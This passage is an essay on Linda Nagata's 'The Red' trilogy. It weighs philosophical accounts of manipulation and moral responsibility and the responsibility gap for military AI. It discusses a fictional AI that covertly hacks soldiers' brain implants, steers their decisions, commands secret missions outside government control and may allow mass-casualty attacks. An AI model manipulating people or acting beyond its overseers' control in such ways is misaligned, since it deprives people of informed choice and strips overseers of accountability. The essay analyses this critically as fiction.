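The button closely resembles a hacked skullnet. But the scientists' intervention guarantees the murder, and nothing in the novel's opening suggests that the Red can guarantee what Shelley does. On patrol, his premonition left him free to hold his fire. If the Red only makes some choices more likely, the first premise applies less strongly to him.

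Pereboom's conclusion also goes much further than any excuse the squad's lawyers had in mind. If it is right and earlier causes determine what people do, Shelley doesn't deserve blame for the deaths on the First Light mission, whether or not the Red was involved, and Sheridan doesn't deserve blame for Coma Day. Pereboom means blame that people deserve simply because they knowingly did wrong, and he could still approve of locking Sheridan up to stop her doing it again. But the argument suits the squad poorly, because its seven soldiers risked execution to hold her to account.

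### Three replies, applied to Shelley

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt denied the first premise. He thought people act freely when they identify with the desire that moves them. A smoker who hates wanting a cigarette does not identify with that desire, while someone who is glad to want to help a friend does. Frankfurt later added that the identification must be active and wholehearted, because an addict may stop opposing her craving only because she has given up the struggle. He thought the desire's origin didn't matter. If a manipulator gives a person a whole new character, Frankfurt wrote, "That person is then morally responsible" for the choices that follow from it.

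On this view, Shelley is responsible for the First Light mission even if the Red gave him the wish to go. He stands by the mission and would rather face a death sentence than disown it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to his remark about the uploads, because he can't find a motive behind it to identify with.

The later books are harder to judge. *Going Dark (The Red #3)* (Reed, 2019) reproduces jacket copy in which Shelley learns that other soldiers have served the Red and accepts his place among them. *Lightspeed*'s reviewer thought these soldiers firmly believe in what they are doing, which would satisfy Frankfurt. The blogger Siderite, in *The Trials (The Red #2) and Going Dark (The Red #3)*, saw something closer to Stockholm syndrome, in which others repeatedly coerce the hero into missions that he then talks himself into calling his duty. If Siderite is right, Shelley resembles the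 addict who has given up. His conduct in *The Trials* counts against that reading, because he still worries about his motives and a resigned man would have stopped.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think that responsibility depends partly on a person's history. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* compares views like theirs to the definition of sunburn, since a burn is only a sunburn if the sun caused it, however it looks. For Fischer and Ravizza, people are responsible for what they do when it comes from a process that can respond to reasons and that they have made their own. People make their ordinary deliberation their own as they grow up, by learning that their choices have effects and accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them. That acceptance does not cover a stranger's adjustments to their brain chemistry.

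On Fischer and Ravizza's account, Shelley's responsibility depends on which process sent him on the mission. If he thought about Sheridan's crimes and decided to act, he is responsible, even if the Red had arranged for him to be there. If a chemical push produced the decision instead, he isn't. The uploads complicate this because Shelley now knows that something has used his implants, and he has chosen to keep them and to hide a possible way in. If the Red influences him through that link next month, he will be partly responsible for the result, as a driver who knew his brakes were faulty is partly responsible for a crash.

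In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom classes Fischer's strategy, at least initially, as a soft-line reply, one on which manipulation removes responsibility in some of the cases but not in others. He answers that Plum owns his way of deciding about as much in the first case as in the second, so ownership can't distinguish them. That seems right about the button, which leaves Plum to do his own reasoning afterwards. The same point would apply to Shelley if the Red only nudges him.

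Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, takes a stronger soft line. He argues that when somebody directly manipulates the process leading to an act, that process no longer counts as the person's own intentional agency. If the Red had manipulated Shelley in this way, Shelley would not even have been acting. But Buckareff's reason is that the chain of causes runs through another agent, and the Red may not be one. In Nagata (2019), *A Vignette From the Story World of The Red*, a general tells the president that the Red has "intentionality whether self-aware or not", while an ethicist suggests that complicated adaptive algorithms might explain everything it does. Frankfurt would not need to settle this, because he thought it irrelevant whether natural forces or a deliberate manipulator had shaped a person.

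McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, takes what he calls a hard line, resisting the intuition that a radically manipulated person isn't responsible. He starts from the ordinary man in Pereboom's fourth case, notes how well that man can reason and respond to morality, and works backwards to the first case. If the manipulated man in the first case still has those abilities, the manipulation may not excuse him. McKenna could therefore hold Shelley responsible even if the Red had tampered with his brain, provided Shelley could still weigh what he was doing.

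A novel makes McKenna's position easier to accept than a thought experiment does. Plum is described in a few sentences and seems like a machine, but readers follow Shelley's reasoning for hundreds of pages. An opponent can answer that readers forget about the manipulation. That answer works for many stories about programmed characters but less well for this one, because Shelley keeps mentioning it.

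Frankfurt, McKenna, and Fischer and Ravizza can all hold Shelley responsible if the Red only warned him or arranged his circumstances. They disagree about a direct push to his brain. Frankfurt and McKenna could still hold him responsible in that case, while Fischer and Ravizza probably would not. Pereboom would excuse him in all these cases, as long as earlier causes determined what he did. A push to the brain is also the influence Shelley is least able to detect, so even if he knew all these arguments, he might not know which verdict applied to him.

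### Whether it matters

Who made the choice, Shelley or the Red, hardly matters to the people whose lives are at stake. If a nuclear device doesn't go off, the people living near it survive, whatever motivated the man who found it. The soldiers Shelley saved in the Sahel survived even though the warning came from a hacked implant. The difference starts to matter when somebody has to decide whether to send him out again, because if he is following the Red, he will do what his own sense of justice requires only as long as the two agree.

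Praise and blame still matter when many lives are at stake. People died on the First Light mission, and their families can reasonably ask whether Shelley killed them or the Red used him to do it. The same question applies to his medals. If the Red's influence excuses the killings, it also takes away some of his credit for Black Cross, unless he can show that the Red interfered only with First Light. He can't show that, and he doesn't try. He says that he and his squad did everything the charges describe and that they had good reasons, and most of the philosophers here would accept the mission as his own on those grounds. They would also hold him responsible for leaving the link open and telling nobody, a smaller decision that he makes in a hurry and barely examines.

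## Whether the Red serves humanity, and who answers for it

Shelley can take responsibility for the First Light mission and still have reason to regret it if he was serving a bad plan. Nobody in the trilogy learns for certain what the Red's plan is. The characters have to infer it from the Red's actions, which fit several different aims.

### A guardian against nuclear war

The simplest account is that the Red wants to stop people from destroying themselves. Publishers Weekly called it "apparently dedicated to avoiding nuclear war", and the first two novels partly support this. Shelley, whom it kept alive in the Sahel, later got the codes from Black Cross that disarmed the bombs in the cities. In *The Trials* he hunts down the devices that other billionaires have kept, including the one in orbit. Liptak concluded from the two books that something had chosen Shelley to improve the world by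 removing its nuclear weapons one at a time.

The obvious objection to the idea that the Red serves humanity is that it didn't prevent the deaths on Coma Day, which Raets put in the tens of thousands and Browning in the hundreds of thousands. But Sheridan aimed those bombs at the Red, so it had strong reason to stop them for its own sake. It probably didn't know about them or couldn't act in time. Shelley says at the start of *The Trials* that the Red can reach anything linked to the Cloud if it has long enough, but an improvised bomb doesn't have to be linked to anything.

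Sheridan's choice of target also weakens the case for a guardian. The Red would hunt down nuclear weapons that threatened it even if it cared nothing for people. *Going Dark by Linda Nagata*, a reader review by mburnamfink, describes Shelley's later missions as responses to threats to the AI's existence or to world security, and a nuclear bomb can threaten both. A better test would be a danger to people that left the servers running, such as an engineered disease. In the third book, the Red sends soldiers to a suspected biological weapons laboratory. This is weak evidence for a guardian, because a network needs people to keep its power stations running.

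The Red also fails to save many people closer to Shelley, including Ransom, Kendrick and Lissa, though it has taken trouble to protect Shelley himself. Ray Logan, Shelley's lieutenant in *Going Dark*, had a bad feeling before a raid in Bolivia and argued that the intelligence was wrong. He was right, but the local troops found children inside and opened fire anyway. Nagata doesn't say in that chapter whether the feeling came from the Red. If it did, the Red warned someone who had no power to call off the raid. An AI that cared only about the survival of the species could accept all of these deaths.

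### Managed chaos

One character in *The Trials*, whom Browning quotes without naming, has a less comforting theory. The character says the Red lets the world become unstable because instability opens up "social experiments and adventure games", in which real people often die. It keeps each conflict limited so that "no one gets to destroy the world". Browning adds that some people think the Red has no endpoint and just exploits possibilities, even when they conflict. Jacket copy for *Going Dark* repeats the phrase "managed chaos" and warns that steering history away from existential threats doesn't make the world more orderly.

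This theory explains the drama better than the guardian theory does, because an AI acting only for safety would have little use for an audience. A failed protester gets to bring down a billionaire on camera, and a hit show makes him famous for it. Nicoll joked that the ratings for Sheridan's attack must have been great, and added that ratings are a major part of what is going on.

Coma Day is a problem for this theory too, because seven nuclear explosions and a ruined economy are hard to describe as a moderated game, especially when the moderator was the target. A believer can reply that the world survived, but by that standard every disaster short of the end of the world counts as successful management, and the theory can't be refuted while anyone is alive.

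If the theory is true, the Red is worse than a guardian that sometimes fails. Shelley may have wanted to be a hero, but the people who lived near the data exchanges had not agreed to die to make him one. Thomas Dunahee, one of his soldiers in the third book, lost his parents and sisters in Seattle on Coma Day, joined the army as soon as the recruiting office reopened, and was working for the Red fourteen months later. If the Red allowed the attack, it helped turn him into its own recruit.

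### A marketing program that never stopped

Shelley repeats the rumour that the Red began as a marketing AI. If so, it may still work in a similar way. An advertising system learns what each person responds to and offers more of it. Without a product to sell, the Red might keep matching people with whatever holds their attention. mburnamfink saw promise in a Red that is descended from advertising software and tries to give people happy endings, "whatever that might mean", but complained that *Going Dark* does little with the idea.

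The theory fits the Red's tendency to work through small events in individual lives. It would also explain why nobody can find a grand plan, since there would be only many personal ones. But people's wishes conflict, as when Sheridan wanted the Red destroyed and Shelley wanted Lissa alive.

Talk of happy endings also makes marketing sound kinder than it is. A company usually studies its customers' wishes to sell them things, and people often respond to things that are bad for them. Someone who responds strongly to danger would get more of it. That describes Shelley's life rather well, and it's hard to say that this serves him.

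### Why recovering the bombs doesn't settle it

If Shelley's squad recovers every nuclear device, the result is good, but it gives Shelley almost no reason to prefer one account of the Red over another. The recovery is about equally likely if the Red is a guardian or a manager that needs the world to continue. The same is true if the Red is a marketing program, provided that enough of its targets want the devices recovered or that it needs them alive. It is also true if a billionaire has secretly taken control of the Red, because he would not want his rivals to have nuclear weapons.

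He also sees a biased sample, because he knows about the threats the Red sends him to deal with but not about those it ignores or finds useful. It would help him more to know what the Red does when protecting people requires it to give something up, but he rarely sees that.

A good record is still less reassuring because someone could take control of the Red. Browning noted that more people want to control it as rumours of it spread. By the third book, according to Liptak, some of them hope to rule the world through it. Anyone who succeeded would gain its access to the whole network, including soldiers' heads. Sheridan therefore had reason to want the Red gone, but her method killed a great many people and left it running.

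### The accidental war in *Going Dark*

In the third book Shelley works for the Red knowingly. He is a captain in Existential Threat Management, a secret force of soldiers whom the army believes to be dead. The force travels on forged orders and spends money stolen from a billionaire. In the opening chapter, which is available on Nagata's website, a US Navy submarine carries his squad under the Arctic ice to an oil-drilling platform in waters that Canada claims. The platform houses laboratories whose security the Red can't get through. The squad assumes that anything so well hidden is probably dangerous, so its job is to break in and look. Its last two missions of this kind turned up illicit drug laboratories, which it would not normally bother with.

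The third is worse, because the laboratory turns out to be doing secret pharmaceutical work and the raid sets off a small war that could spread. Nicoll (2016) remarked in *A Thief in the Night* that the squad may itself have become an existential threat. A disgruntled member then exposes the unit, and the US government takes it back under formal control.

Before the raid, Shelley has already begun to suspect that the Red has "multiple aspects, not all of them in sync", which may explain what is wrong. Liptak describes it as an intelligence but not necessarily an individual, with parts that may work against each other, and says that people can fool and manipulate it. Publishers Weekly also raises the possibility that other AIs with different missions have evolved. Shelley's new commanders tell him about a campaign of murder and sabotage that would empower a tiny minority at the public's expense,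 and Nicoll hints that a machine may be behind it.

If the Red has several parts, it may have no single purpose, and each of the theories might be true of some part of it. But this idea explains too much, because someone could invent a part to account for whatever the Red did next.

Shelley's practical advice is better than any of the theories. When a new recruit boasts that the squad can't lose with the Red on its side, Shelley tells him never to trust it and asks, "If the Red could control the situation, why send us in at all?" The Red needs soldiers because there are places it can't see into and things it can't do, and in those situations the soldiers have to decide for themselves.

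### Leaving the Red unexplained

Liptak enjoyed the trilogy but thought its momentum fizzled out. He said its unanswered questions, including what the Red's end game is and why it chose Shelley, kept the books from being truly great. NetMassimo's *Going Dark by Linda Nagata* also found it disappointing at times that the Red stays in the background, but defended this. Shelley tells the story, so readers know only what he knows, just as ordinary people usually know only part of what governments and factions have done and have to decide how far to trust the official version.

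Another reason to leave the Red unexplained is that if it told Shelley what it wanted, he would have no grounds for believing it, since a skilled manipulator's explanation might be more manipulation. Nagata could still have given readers better evidence without a confession from it, and Liptak is right to want more about why the Red chose Shelley, because so much of the story depends on that. Nagata told Liptak that she wanted to resist science fiction's temptation to reach for "an alternate, essentially spiritual dimension" and to keep the ending within a soldier's experience of war.

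Her remarks about AI at the time are consistent with this. Nagata (2015), in *SF Signal Interview & Storybundle*, made fun of the standard plot in which a program becomes self-aware, starts acting human and "becomes a pain in the ass", a change she didn't think was very useful. The Red needs to be clever but not conscious. Nagata told Liptak that people were already meeting very clever systems that weren't conscious, though conscious AI looked "as far away as ever".

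Two years later, in Schneider's *10 Questions with Nebula Award Winner @LindaNagata*, Nagata listed AI among the things that had recently seemed like science fiction and now existed. Her homepage, which she updated in February 2026, has no newer opinion on AI, though it advertises *Pacific Storm*, a novel about a police officer who lets an AI guide her decisions until it starts to glitch in the hours before a hurricane. The clever systems of 2015 mostly did one job each, while their successors hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks on their own, often in teams. Researchers still have no agreed test for whether any of them is conscious, so the other half of her remark is harder to check.

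### Who could answer for the Red

The Red's makers are the natural people to blame, but nobody knows who they are. If they built a marketing program, they could hardly have foreseen that it would send soldiers to the Arctic. They might still be at fault for releasing software they couldn't keep track of. Nicoll observed that humans in the novel's world long ago lost the ability to follow all the code in the Cloud, so the whole industry would share that fault.

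The case against the defence contractor is stronger, if the rumour about the back door is true. The contractor would have deliberately and secretly built a way into everything, and could easily have foreseen that somebody or something else would find it. It would be responsible for the break-in to Shelley's head, though not for every use the Red then made of that access.

Sheridan is responsible for Coma Day because she arranged the bombing. Even if the Red was as dangerous as she thought, that does not excuse killing the people who lived nearby. The billionaires who kept other devices are responsible for those. The Red's part in these events doesn't reduce her blame or theirs, because nobody has suggested that it made them do it.

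The army's commanders connected soldiers' brains to a network that an intruder could enter. At first they may have just been careless, but after their own investigation found an intruder in Shelley's implants, they could no longer claim ignorance. Shelley's tablet has no network connection while he awaits trial, yet Guidance still opens a link to his head every day.

As Nicoll pointed out, the Red has goals, makes plans and carries them out, whether or not it is intelligent. That makes it a cause of what happens, but people usually blame only someone they expect to understand the complaint and be able to answer it. Nobody knows whether the Red can understand a complaint, and no court could make it answer. If it does understand what it does to people, it deserves blame even though nobody can punish it.

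Shelley's share of the responsibility grows over the trilogy. In the Sahel, he doesn't know the Red exists. By *Going Dark*, he chooses to take missions from it, warns others not to trust it, and breaks into a lab mainly because the lab is secret.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call the worry that none of these people is answerable the "responsibility gap". In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. With an ordinary machine, the maker answers for defects and the operator for misuse. But a machine that learns changes its own behaviour in use, so at some point neither of them can predict it, and nobody can fairly be held responsible if it then does harm.

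Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers can say they warned the army of the risk and that the machine had learned since they built it. The commanding officer can say he didn't order the attack and couldn't have foreseen it. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Because Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be responsible for its deaths, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

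Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave a good reply in "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016). They compared these weapons to bridges and other works of engineering, which no one expects to be perfectly safe. Somebody decides how reliable a bridge must be and in what conditions. If it collapses, the fault may lie with a builder who fell short of the standard, a user who overloaded it, or a regulator who set the standard too low. If they all did their jobs and a freak storm brought it down, it isn't puzzling that nobody is to blame. On this view, a robot weapon needs a proper standard of reliability and people who keep to it.

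The reply works for a weapon that an army tests, buys and chooses to use, but nobody in the army chose the Red. No one decided how often its warnings had to be right or agreed to its presence in Shelley's head, and the army can't turn it off. Sparrow's advice doesn't help either, because an army can't refuse to deploy a system that is already operating without its approval.

Still, people made decisions that gave the Red its opportunities. Commanders chose to link soldiers to a network, Guidance chose to keep the daily uploads, and Shelley chose to hide them. They can answer for those decisions even if nobody can answer for what the Red did next. The Arctic raid is closer to Simpson and Müller's case, because Shelley's squad uses the Red's assignments much as an army uses a weapon. The last two such raids had been mistakes of a sort. A regulator might have stopped the third, but the squad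 is too secret to have one, so its members have to judge for themselves how many mistaken raids are acceptable.

Current policy on military AI places responsibility on people. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a system to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General that even AI that only advises should support human judgement rather than replace it, because the legal duties belong to people. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, but the United States and China did not sign. A soldier can meet these standards only if he knows that an AI is advising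 him. On patrol in the Sahel, Shelley didn't know that an AI was sending his warnings, so he couldn't ask whether anyone had tested it.
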